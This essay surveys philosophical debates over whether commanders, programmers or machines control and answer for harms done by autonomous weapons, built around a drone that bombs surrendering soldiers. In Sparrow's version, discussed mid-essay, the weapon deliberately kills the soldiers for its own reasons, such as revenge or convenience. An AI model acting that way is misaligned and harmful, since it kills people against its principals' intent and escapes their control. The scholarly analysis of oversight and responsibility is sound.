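# Control over outcomes brought about by delegates and autonomous systems

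## What it means to control an outcome that someone or something else brings about

People regularly decide what will be done without doing it themselves. A patient agrees to an operation that a surgeon performs, an employer sends someone to close a deal, and a user starts a program and leaves it to run. Whether any of them controls the result is a question in the philosophy of action and responsibility, and it has practical consequences for law, military ethics and the design of machines. All three are delegating, which means handing another agent or system a decision or a task, with some discretion over how to carry it out. The one who delegates is the principal, and the agent or system that takes on the decision or task is the delegate.

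Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, sets out the problem with an invented case from a future war. A commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. Once activated, the drone selects and carries out actions without further human input. It comes across a column of enemy soldiers who have shown that they want to surrender, wrongly identifies them as legitimate targets, and bombs them. Neither the commander nor any other human picked out the column as a target. If the drone had been remotely controlled, a human, whom some armed forces call the Joint Terminal Attack Controller, would have made the targeting decision, and would probably be responsible if they had chosen to bomb the column.

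Four questions about the bombing are easy to confuse: who did it, who caused it, who controlled it, and who is responsible for it. When a man smashes a window with a hammer, the answer to all four is the same man. When a delegate is involved, the answers can differ.

### Doing and causing

When we say that the drone bombed the soldiers, we treat a machine as something that can act, and philosophers disagree over whether machines can. Himmelreich classes the drone as a merely minimal agent, something that forms beliefs, decides and acts but cannot itself be morally responsible. He uses "decide" in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. He suggests that this way of talking could rest on a functionalist theory of mind, on which a belief or an intention is whatever plays the right part in producing behavior, or on the view that a system has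 beliefs if it is efficient to describe it as having them. Companies and other organized groups may be minimal agents too, and Himmelreich concedes in a note that animals fit the description.

Wood (2026), writing on the military use of autonomous systems, rejects the classification and argues that such systems make no decisions and perform no actions. They execute processes, some deterministic and some running on a probabilistic model, and he calls the results "action-outputs" to avoid the language of agency. If Wood is right, it becomes harder to say who did it, because the only agents on the commander's side are human beings, none of whom chose the column. Himmelreich accepts that the machine makes a decision, but he and Wood both conclude that a person who deploys such a weapon can have a kind of control that matters morally. So whether the drone is an agent does not by itself determine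 who was in control.

The deaths in a case like this have many causes, including the order, the programmers' code, the purchase of the drone and the soldiers' own choice of road. Contributing causally to an outcome may settle little about who is responsible for it. Duff (2009), in *Strict Responsibility, Moral and Criminal*, gives the example of a doctor who restores a patient to health, after which the patient commits crimes that he was previously too ill to commit. The doctor contributed to the crimes, and may even have known what the patient would do, but Duff thinks she can properly deny responsibility for them, since her responsibilities as a doctor are limited to his health and what bears on it.

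Someone can cause an outcome without controlling it. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, contrasts a driver who steers her car to the right with one whose sneeze sends it to the right. Both drivers cause the turn, but only the one who steers controls the car.

### Control and influence

The commander's order raised the chance that these particular soldiers would die. Himmelreich denies that this is enough for control. He holds that a person controls an outcome only if it also would not occur when the person gave no order. Control in this sense means determining whether an event happens, not only influencing how likely it is.

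Suppose that the drone would find and bomb the column on one patrol in twenty. The order then raises the chance of a drone strike on these soldiers from zero to five percent. This meets one of the two conditions for control, because there would be no strike without the order. It does not meet the other, because on nineteen patrols out of twenty the commander gives the same order and the column is not hit. Suppose instead that the drone is certain to strike, but an artillery unit outside the commander's authority is about to shell the same soldiers anyway. The order guarantees their deaths, but the commander still does not control whether they die, because the artillery would kill them without it. In the original case, the order does determine something broader and vaguer, which is whether anyone in the region is at risk from this drone at all, and Himmelreich bases his own account of command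 on that.

A principal's control also depends on what the principal can do after giving the order. Wood follows military writers in classifying systems by a human's place in the "loop" of decision and action. When a human is in the loop, they take a direct part in the decision and must approve each action. When a human is on the loop, the system carries out its mission unaided, but the human can override it at any point while it acts. When humans are off the loop, nobody can guide or override the system after release. The drone that bombs the surrendering soldiers is a system of this third kind. Himmelreich grants that the commander might have kept a communication link open, but adds that permanent contact has operational disadvantages.

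These labels describe when a human can step in, which is a poor measure of how much the human controls. Wood points out that an operator may have the job of pressing the button that releases each weapon, yet understand neither the machine nor the situation it is in. Such an operator is in the loop but controls very little. By contrast, a person who sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit approves none of its later adjustments to the heating and air conditioning, but Wood thinks this person plainly controls the temperature. He calls this sort of control "guidance control", a term from a theory that Fischer developed with Mark Ravizza.

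### Guidance control and regulative control

Himmelreich's test depends on what would have happened without the order. Fischer thinks there is a kind of control for which this need not matter, and he uses two stories about a car to distinguish it from the more familiar kind.

In the ordinary story, the car works well. The driver wants to turn right, signals, turns the wheel and takes the car round the corner. She could have decided to go left instead, and the car would have gone left. Fischer calls this power to bring about a different course "regulative control".

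In the other story, the steering has a fault that the driver doesn't know about. If she tried to steer in any direction but right, the car would veer right exactly as it does when she steers it there. But she wants to turn right and never tries anything else, and the wheel responds to her hands as it always has. She has guidance control because she guides the car just as the first driver does, though she couldn't have made it go anywhere else. *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (Fischer 1999), an earlier paper, marks the difference with a preposition: one can control one's behavior, and be in control of it, without having control *over* it.

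Guidance control has two components. The first is suitable responsiveness to reasons. A person meets this condition if the process that led her to act, such as ordinary deliberation, would lead her to choose and act differently in a range of situations that gave her good reason to. The second is ownership, which requires that the process be her own. A person under hypnosis or secret electrical stimulation of the brain might respond well to reasons and still lack ownership.

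Fischer argues that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. His 1999 paper supports this with an example in which Jones deliberates and votes for Gore. Without Jones's knowledge, a neurosurgeon has put a device in his brain that would have made him choose Gore if he had been about to choose Bush. Jones chooses Gore on his own, so the device only monitors him. Jones could not have voted otherwise, yet Fischer finds it hard to deny that Jones is responsible for his vote.

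The philosopher Keith Wyma, whom Fischer discusses, disagrees. He recalls learning to ride a bicycle at four, with his father running alongside, arms around him but not holding him up. He could not have fallen, but he could have wobbled enough for his father to grab him, and Wyma thinks this bit of leeway made the ride his own achievement. Fischer replies that in cases like the voting booth any such escape from responsibility would happen by accident, and that an alternative the agent does not voluntarily take is too flimsy to make him responsible for what he actually does.

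The father in the bicycle story, who is not Wyma's concern, also has a kind of control. He does none of the riding, but he can step in at any moment, and whether the boy falls is up to him. He is on the loop, with regulative control over the fall, but he does not guide the bicycle. The commander of the drone could only choose whether to launch it and could not intervene once it was in the air. Whether the commander controlled the bombing depends on the kind of control meant. Himmelreich models his own definition on regulative control and concludes that the commander did not control the bombing of this column, but he grants that on the guidance conception the commander seems to have controlled it.

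### Responsibility, answerability and blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something we would normally describe as a war crime. He considers several candidates, including the people who designed or programmed the weapon and the officer who ordered its use. Whether any of them is responsible depends on what responsibility requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually name two conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. The agent must have had an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting (the control condition) and must have been aware of the right things (the knowledge, or epistemic, condition).

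In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John does not seem to be to blame if he thought the button was a light switch or did not know that Mary was there. To be blameworthy, he might have to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and his alternatives, but philosophers dispute each of these requirements. On consequences, some require a belief about the specific kind of event that occurred, here a broken arm, while others think it is enough to believe that someone might get hurt. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it is the agent's own fault, as it would be if John had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet without reading it.

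The same applies to the commander, who did not foresee these soldiers' deaths but almost certainly knew that drones make mistakes. Himmelreich thinks a commander is likely to meet the knowledge condition, for three reasons. No human or machine identifies legitimate targets perfectly, armed forces test new weapons and would tell commanders how often they malfunction, and the foresight we demand of people plausibly rises with the stakes and the duties of their role. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right, since it relies on the more permissive view of what a person has to foresee. The knowledge and control conditions may also not be fully separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the orthodox view keeps them distinct, but some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control. On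 their view, a commander with no idea what the drone is likely to do would lack control as well as knowledge.

"Responsible" is also ambiguous because it can mean answerable or blameworthy. Duff understands responsibility as answerability, so a person is responsible for something if others can properly call on her to account for it. Blame is a later step. If Mary has damaged John's car, she can admit that she must answer for the damage and still avert blame by offering a justification or an excuse. A criminal trial has the same structure, since the prosecution must first prove the offense, and only then does the defendant need a defense such as duress.

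Himmelreich relies on this distinction. In one of his cases, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers after an injured climber who will otherwise die, and everyone knows the risk. The rescue fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision to take that risk, and perhaps owes an apology, but is blameworthy only if the decision was, say, negligent or reckless. Calling the drone's commander responsible in this sense is likewise a weaker claim than calling the commander guilty.

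Duff adds that people are answerable to someone in particular and in a particular role, and he describes three ways a woman might refuse to answer for a broken window. She can say that she had no causal part in it and no power to prevent it, that protecting the window was not her job, or that the window was her own and nobody else's concern. The commander can't say any of these things, having sent the drone, held the job of directing the use of force, and killed other people's sons. But the commander can still reply that the drone picked the target and that its choice was beyond anyone's control. The responsibility gap argument rests on that reply and concludes that no one is responsible for such a bombing.

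Sparrow and, before him, Andreas Matthias accept that the machine made the decision and that nobody controls the outcome. Himmelreich holds that commanders control whatever would happen if they gave an order and would not happen otherwise. For Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, a system is under human control only if its behavior responds to the moral reasons that human beings have in the situation. Wood holds that the principal exercises control before the launch, by deciding to hand over the task and by setting limits on its place, time and target.

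## The case that nobody controls what an autonomous system decides

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility, in which the operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it has a flaw. He thinks this division follows control. An operating manual sets out how the machine will behave, which lets the operator use it to carry out her own decisions, and so control passes from the maker to her. He applies this even to a candle, whose manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

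Matthias, drawing on Fischer and Ravizza, holds that having control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among suitable alternatives, so setting a machine going is not enough. He imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, in a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, in his view, neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost.

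### Machines that learn

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the decision depended on data the vehicle gathered after it reached Mars. Matthias makes the same point about an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator will eventually minimize overall waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

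Matthias describes programmers losing control by degrees. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect and correct every step. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from written rules, the programmer may not know how the system will search through the rules, but can still read and change them. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which people can test only by giving the network examples. In reinforcement learning, a system keeps changing through trial and error while it is in use, so tests can't guarantee how it will behave later. Its designer also has to let it make errors so that it can learn from them.

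Supervision cannot always make up for this loss. Some machines have information that the person watching them lacks, and others, such as the controller of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower, work too fast for anyone to follow. Matthias concludes that morality and law must find a way to deal with harms for which it would be unjust to hold any human responsible. He does not recommend giving up such machines, since he thinks simpler programs could not do their work.

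### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons and reaches a harsher conclusion. The case of the surrendering column was originally his. He stipulates that the weapon fully understands the situation and bombs the soldiers for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, to frighten onlookers, or in revenge for robots the enemy has destroyed. The bombing therefore can't be explained as a mistake or malfunction.

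Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow argues that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

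The commander accepted the risk by sending the weapon, and armed forces favor holding the commander responsible. Sparrow objects that the commander's orders influence what the weapon does but do not determine it. The more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for the deaths.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that only something we could punish can be responsible, and that punishment has to make its object suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless its suffering had the same moral claim on us as a person's. He doubts that any machine will ever meet that condition. If one did, sending it to war in place of a soldier would be no better morally, because its death would matter as much as the soldier's.

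He adds a premise about war. Respect for enemies requires at least that someone can answer for the decision to kill them, and their families are entitled to know who that is and what the reasons were. He allows for the occasional accident, but not for a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody to hold responsible. Step by step, the argument is as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a death only if the person had control over what brought it about.
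2. The programmers of a weapon that chooses its own targets do not control which targets it attacks.
3. *The control premise:* the commander who sends the weapon into action does not control this either.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So when such a weapon wrongly kills people, nobody is responsible for their deaths.
7. It is wrong to fight with a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.
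8. So it is wrong to fight with weapons that choose their own targets.

An army could decree that the commander is responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would be unjust to the commander. An army could also require a human to approve every attack. He grants that this would avoid the problem for a time, but expects armies to abandon the rule. Combat is getting faster, enemies can cut the communication link, and a force that waits for human approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. Approval also does not always help, because a pilot who fires at whatever a computer has marked as hostile makes the final decision but relies on the computer's judgment.

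### Unpredictability and choice

The control premise would be weak if it meant only that commanders cannot predict exactly what an autonomous weapon will hit. Artillery shells also land off target, and we hold the officer who ordered the fire responsible for the people those shells kill. Sparrow grants that if autonomous weapons are unpredictable only in this way, the officer who uses them is responsible too.

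Sparrow thinks autonomy must be more than a limit on our ability to predict. If that were all it was, a more autonomous weapon would be less dependable, but armies expect smart weapons to hit the intended targets more reliably than dumb ones. He concludes that a smart weapon is different because it chooses its target and could choose another. He admits that the meaning of this "could" remains "somewhat mysterious", and that explaining it would take a theory of free will.

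Sparrow compares machines with child soldiers to argue that something can make choices without being responsible for them. Children make many decisions, but they do not fully understand the moral significance of killing, so it is not appropriate to punish them. A child sent to assassinate someone might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. But because the child can make decisions, the child might also decide to kill someone else, whereas the bomb can only miss. Sparrow concludes that the adults who order children into battle do not control them, and that when a child army fights, "no one is in control". He expects machines to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

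The assassin example is the best support Sparrow gives the control premise, because it separates control from reliability. It also makes the premise depend on machines really choosing. Wood denies that they decide anything, so he could treat an autonomous weapon as an elaborate artillery shell, and then the commander would be responsible by Sparrow's own reasoning. This comparison is a greater problem for Matthias, whose case depends mostly on prediction. He argues that statistics do not help, since knowing that 97 percent of elevators perform within 1 percent of the optimum does not guarantee that this one will. But a gunner has no such guarantee about the next shell either.

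### Setting the standard of reliability

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. Their example is the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in northern Uganda and neighboring countries. They have no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings these children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone not fully competent to use it, such as a rifle to a child or car keys to an unaccompanied learner driver, and people are responsible for the results of their negligence.

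They accept that some killings by children leave nobody fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the murder, no one was fully responsible for it. But somebody always arms an autonomous weapon and sends it out to kill, and nobody had done that with the boys.

To work out who that is, Simpson and Müller look at how we divide responsibility for engineered things. Each such thing has what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have, given what it costs, what it is worth and who would suffer if it failed. A bridge might have to carry vehicles of up to five tons for a hundred years. If it collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and probably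 so is the official who inspected it. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

Public authorities would have to set the standard for how reliably an autonomous weapon must attack only combatants. Engineers would have to build the weapon to that standard, and commanders would have to use it only within the limits the authorities had set. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Commanders would need to control only whether, where and when to use the weapon, not which targets it chooses.

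Some deaths would still be nobody's fault. Suppose morality permits a weapon that attacks one noncombatant for every hundred combatants, and a weapon meets that standard exactly. Noncombatants die, though everyone has done what they should. Simpson and Müller accept this "blameworthiness gap" and argue that using the weapon can still be permissible if it exposes noncombatants on the other side to less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

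Critics may object that the country with the robots protects its own soldiers by shifting danger onto foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing ways of distributing risk. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, yet the policy seems wrong because it puts a million people in greater danger for the sake of the rest. Another policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million. Expected deaths fall to 10, and everyone is safer, though some gain more than others. Robots that made fewer targeting errors than human soldiers would be like this second policy. Simpson and Müller concede that it is hard to know whether robots would make fewer errors.

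Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, challenge step 1 of the argument more directly. They argue that people can be responsible for how a course of events ends even if they cannot control it after starting it. Suppose someone who knows she has epilepsy drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car at that moment, but she is responsible because she knew the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive. The commander likewise knows what kinds of harm an autonomous weapon can do, though not when or where it will do them. Gong (2025) proposes a related rule that, when nobody seems responsible, responsibility should go primarily to the people who voluntarily used their control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit.

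The epileptic driver still controlled whether she got into the car, and the commander still controlled the launch. Control over an earlier step may be enough for responsibility, so the example challenges the inference from the control premise to the conclusion that nobody is responsible. Sparrow could reply that the weapon's attack is a choice, whereas a seizure is not. He would then have to explain why a choice by something that cannot be responsible should excuse the person who relied on it. Lauwaert and Oimann themselves accept that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

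### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist, a position they had already taken in a 2023 paper. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but there is no human to blame for it. They think this is incoherent because if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there cannot be a reason to do the impossible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

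This argument works only against their definition. The overview *Responsibility gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories let us attribute and the amount that robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. That definition is consistent, since the intuitions could be wrong. The argument also fails against Himmelreich's definition, which depends only on whether a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object separately to his comparison, because a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than a competent adult, and young children are not blameworthy for the harm they do. They suspect that people who see a gap have overlooked a simpler explanation. Sometimes the harm is an accident and nobody is to blame. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is for a crash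 he was too drunk to avoid, or as negligent engineers are when their self-driving car hits someone.

They are concerned that the machine itself lacks control, and they distinguish two kinds of control to explain this. An agent has causal control over an action or a consequence if it performed the action or caused the consequence. This is a very weak kind of control, which even Fischer's sneezing driver has. An agent has moral control if it can recognize moral reasons and act on them, which is close to what Fischer calls guidance control. The drone that bombs the column has causal control over the bombing but no moral control, because it cannot recognize that the soldiers' surrender is a reason to spare them.

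An agent has a control gap when its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is not a moral agent, should imitate. How much control it should have depends on the risk it poses. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely, because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A sober, careful driver dazzled by the sun may cause an accident as bad as a drunk driver's without having a control gap. Machines may have to meet a higher standard than people, whose weaknesses we might forgive. Those who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gap, and they are to blame for leaving it open even if nobody gets hurt. A commander who decides where to launch a weapon would presumably share this duty.

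Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to carry it out:

- **Moral agency.** Developers could make the machine a full moral agent, able to respond to moral reasons itself.
- **Meaningful human control.** Operators could understand the machine well enough to step in and correct it, so that they and the machine together do what it could not do alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed this as a remedy for responsibility gaps.
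- **Safety engineering.** Engineers could add barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage, which reduces the amount of moral control the machine needs.
- **Social control.** Laws or industry rules could restrict where and how people use the machine, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

An operator who could see that the soldiers in the column were surrendering, and could call off the attack, would provide meaningful human control. A ban on using the drone wherever troops might surrender would be social control.

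In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the existing concept of a responsibility gap is defective and splits it in two. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* is a failure to distribute control as it should be distributed. The 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* near Zeebrugge, which killed nearly 200 people, shows how the first can arise. As Lauwaert and Oimann describe it, one crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the ship was poorly designed. Several people were responsible, but it was very hard to say who was responsible for what. Veluwenkamp's division covers this case, but apparently not the one Matthias and Sparrow described, in which nobody is to blame.

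### What is left of the argument

A narrow form of the control premise is not refuted, because none of these replies shows that the commander controls which column the weapon bombs. Himmelreich agrees that the commander does not control this, but argues that commanders are responsible because they control something broader.

The claim that nobody is responsible is much weaker, and both of its defenders concede points that undermine it. Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are to blame, and Matthias accepts that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. If people can be responsible for a machine's errors because of what they did earlier, a gap in responsibility remains only where nobody did anything wrong at any stage, or where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

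Simpson and Müller accept that such deaths will happen, so their remaining dispute with Sparrow is whether an army may use a weapon that causes them. They reply to his demand for respect by predicting that people will get used to robots, as they got used to artillery, and will stop seeing death by machine as a special insult. That may be true, but it does not address the families' claim to know who is responsible and why their relatives died. If everyone has met the required standard, the most anyone can tell the families is who set it, who launched the weapon and why those people thought the risk acceptable.

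## Control as dependence of the outcome on an order

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, so he needs a definition of control to say what the commander of a patrolling drone does control. On his definition, which he calls "robust tracking control", a person controls whether an outcome occurs if three things are true:

1. There is an order that the person can give.
2. If the person gave this order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
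3. If the person did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

He uses "order" loosely, so a mission description typed into a drone's software is an order as long as the software can interpret it.

### How the definition works

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) to explain knowledge. Roughly, he held that you know something only if your belief tracks the facts, meaning that you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" is right whenever the tank is full, but it doesn't track the fuel, because it would show the same reading if the tank were empty. Himmelreich applies both conditions to orders, so that the outcome must be one that would occur if the order were given and would not occur if it were not.

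By "robust," Himmelreich means that the outcome must occur every time in similar situations. Without this requirement, a lucky shot would pass, because on David Lewis's standard theory of "if" statements like these, condition 2 would be true whenever the commander gave the order and the outcome occurred. Himmelreich does not say which situations count as similar, but he has to leave out rare malfunctions. Even an excellent weapon sometimes fails to launch, and if those failures counted, no commander would control anything.

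The definition is permissive in other ways. An outcome can combine alternatives, such as "this bridge or that bridge collapses". The order need not mention the outcome, and the person giving it need not want the outcome, so people can control outcomes they did not intend.

Himmelreich offers the three conditions only as sufficient for control, so someone who fails to meet them might still have control of another kind. This is enough for his purpose, since he only has to find one relevant thing that the commander controls. But he also uses them to show that the commander does *not* control the particular bombing, and sufficient conditions can't show that. This doesn't weaken his reply to Sparrow and Matthias, who agree that the commander doesn't control the particular bombing. But he has not refuted anyone who thinks that the commander controls it too.

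### Two commands

In Command 1, the first of Himmelreich's test cases, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb an enemy compound at a certain time, and the weapon does so. The weapon is reliable, so it would bomb the compound in every similar situation in which the commander gave the order. Nobody else is in charge of the area, so without the order there would be no bombing. The commander therefore controls whether the weapon bombs the compound, and Himmelreich concludes that commanders don't always lack control over what autonomous weapons do. Sparrow could accept this, since the commander picked the target.

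In Command 2, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and has no contact with it during the mission. The weapon finds a target that it must attack at once or not at all, correctly classifies the target as legitimate, and attacks. Himmelreich says that the commander did not control whether the weapon bombed this target, because in similar situations it would have bombed a different target or none. The commander lacked control because of the discretion given to the weapon, not because of any error.

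Himmelreich then distinguishes two outcomes. The *particular outcome* is that the weapon is in action and bombs this target. The *probabilistic outcome* is that the weapon is in action and bombs some target or none. Every possible course of events in which the particular outcome occurs is also one in which the probabilistic outcome occurs. He argues that the commander controls the probabilistic outcome but not the particular one.

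To illustrate the definition, suppose there are 1,000 missions similar to the one on which the drone bombed the surrendering soldiers. If the commander gives the order, the drone carries out a wrongful bombing on 20 missions, a lawful one on 600 and none on the other 380. If the commander does not give the order, there is no bombing on any of them. The column of soldiers is the target in only one of the 20 wrongful bombings.

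| Outcome | Missions on which it occurs with the order | Missions on which it occurs without the order | Meets the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone bombs this column | 1 | 0 | No, condition 2 fails |
| The drone bombs someone wrongfully | 20 | 0 | No, condition 2 fails |
| The drone bombs some target | 620 | 0 | No, condition 2 fails |
| The drone bombs some target or none | 1,000 | 1,000 | No, condition 3 fails |
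| The drone is in action and bombs some target or none | 1,000 | 0 | Yes |

The commander does not even control whether there is a bombing, although the order makes one more likely than not. The commander would still lack this control if 999 in 1,000 missions ended in a bombing, unless there were some reason to exclude the one without a bombing as not relevantly similar.

The outcomes in the last two rows differ only in whether they include the drone's deployment. "The drone bombs some target or none" is true whatever happens, even if the drone never leaves the hangar, so no order could make a difference to it. Himmelreich's short description of the probabilistic outcome leaves out the deployment, but he explains that he means to include it.

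### Three claims that cannot all be true

Many people will feel that the commander is responsible for the bombing of this column, and not merely for something more general. Himmelreich shows that this feeling leads to a contradiction if we combine it with what he has already accepted. At least one of these claims must be false:

- The commander does not control the particular outcome.
- Responsibility requires control.
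- The commander is responsible for the particular outcome.

Philosophers have rejected each of them. Anyone who thinks that guidance control is enough can reject the first.

Three groups reject the second. Believers in resultant moral luck think that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. On their view, if two people drive equally drunk and only one hits a child, that driver is responsible for more. Others, including Susan Wolf and Angela Smith, think that people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgments and attitudes, so the commander is responsible for the bombing so far as it reflects how much the commander cared about such mistakes. A third group traces responsibility back to an earlier act that the person did control, as with the epileptic who chose to drive. Himmelreich argues that all responsibility is indirect on such a theory, so the complaint that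 the commander is only indirectly responsible has little to do with autonomous weapons.

Himmelreich rejects the third claim. This lets him grant Sparrow and Matthias as much as possible, but he has to explain why so many people find the claim plausible. He thinks we are sure the commander has to answer for something but much less sure what. We naturally ask the commander to justify taking a risk, and we often speak of people being responsible for the risks they take.

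### Random Killing and Failed Rescue

Himmelreich supports this with a case he calls Random Killing. A killer has two people at his mercy and a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. He switches it on, and victim 1 dies. He controlled whether one of the two died, but not whether victim 1 did. He is plainly responsible, even if he hoped the machine would kill victim 2. Himmelreich says the killer's responsibility rests partly on his control over the broader outcome. We can still treat him exactly as we otherwise would, and the sentence "the killer is responsible for victim 1's death" may still be true, depending on what such sentences mean.

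Similarly, Braham and van Hees (2009) point out in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that someone who vetoes every female candidate in an election may be responsible for the election of a man without being responsible for the election of Bob in particular.

In both cases, though, the person guarantees the kind of result. Somebody is certain to die once the killer switches on the machine, and a man is certain to win once the vetoes are cast. The commander's order does not guarantee a bombing of any kind, and on 380 of the invented missions the drone bombs nothing. To make the killer more like the commander, suppose that his machine kills one of the two people on one occasion in fifty and otherwise does nothing. He then controls whether the two are in danger, but not whether anyone dies. If victim 1 dies, we would hardly hold the killer less responsible than before. So control over a risk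 does seem to be enough to make someone responsible.

But the altered case also shows a drawback of Himmelreich's view. A second killer, whose machine happens to spare both people, has exactly the same control as the first. If responsibility depends on control, and each controls only the risk, it is hard to see how the first killer could be responsible for more. Believers in moral luck claim that outcomes affect responsibility, but Himmelreich says explicitly that he is not making that claim. Those who think that the first killer is responsible for a death, and the second only for a risk, will prefer to reject one of the other two claims.

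The killer means to do harm, whereas the drone's commander wanted the drone to attack only legitimate targets. Himmelreich uses Failed Rescue, the mountain rescue case in which a climber and a ranger die, to show that this intention does not relieve the drone's commander of responsibility. The rescue commander has to answer for the decision even though the result was the opposite of what everyone wanted.

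The rescue matches the drone case only in part. Himmelreich restricts his thesis to choices in which deploying the weapon risks harm and not deploying it does not. Only the ranger's death fits this restriction, because without the commander's order the ranger would have lived and the climber would still have died. Many military decisions are like the climber's case, because not deploying a drone may leave friendly troops or civilians unprotected. A commander who has to justify taking a risk in such cases must compare it with the risk of doing nothing.

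Himmelreich extends his answer to weapons that kill the wrong people on purpose, as the weapon in Sparrow's story does. He thinks the commander has the same control whether the weapon kills them on purpose or by mistake. A commander who launches the weapon takes the risk of malice along with the risk of error. The commander might be better able to foresee one than the other, but that affects the knowledge condition for responsibility, not control.

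### Is this only control over deployment?

The probabilistic outcome passes the test suspiciously easily. Every drone in action bombs some target or none, so "the drone is in action and bombs some target or none" describes the same possible courses of events as "the drone is in action". Controlling the probabilistic outcome is therefore just controlling whether the drone goes into action, and neither Sparrow nor Matthias denied that someone controls that.

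Nobody would conclude that the commander has any control over the rain in Lima, but one could use the same trick to show otherwise. The outcome "the drone is in action, and it rains in Lima or it doesn't" also occurs on all 1,000 missions with the order and on none without it, and it meets all three conditions.

Himmelreich answers that the commander, like anyone who has to decide under risk, must answer for taking the risk. This is a good answer, but it relies on something missing from his description of the probabilistic outcome. The order changes the chance that the drone will bomb people wrongfully, but not the chance of rain. We can include the chance of a wrongful bombing in the outcome itself, as in "people in this region face a 2 percent risk of a wrongful bombing." This is true on all 1,000 missions with the order and on none without it. So the commander controls this outcome by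 Himmelreich's definition. The outcome is also more than the drone's deployment, because deploying the same drone over an empty desert would put almost nobody at risk.

Himmelreich describes his conclusion as control over a risk of harm, so this is probably what he has in mind. It is also more useful in practice. Suppose one order would lead to a wrongful bombing on one mission in 10,000 and another on one in five. Under either order, the drone is in action and bombs some target or none, but a commander who gives the second has far more to justify. Commanders can usually choose among many orders, and the limits that Wood discusses are one way to lower the risk.

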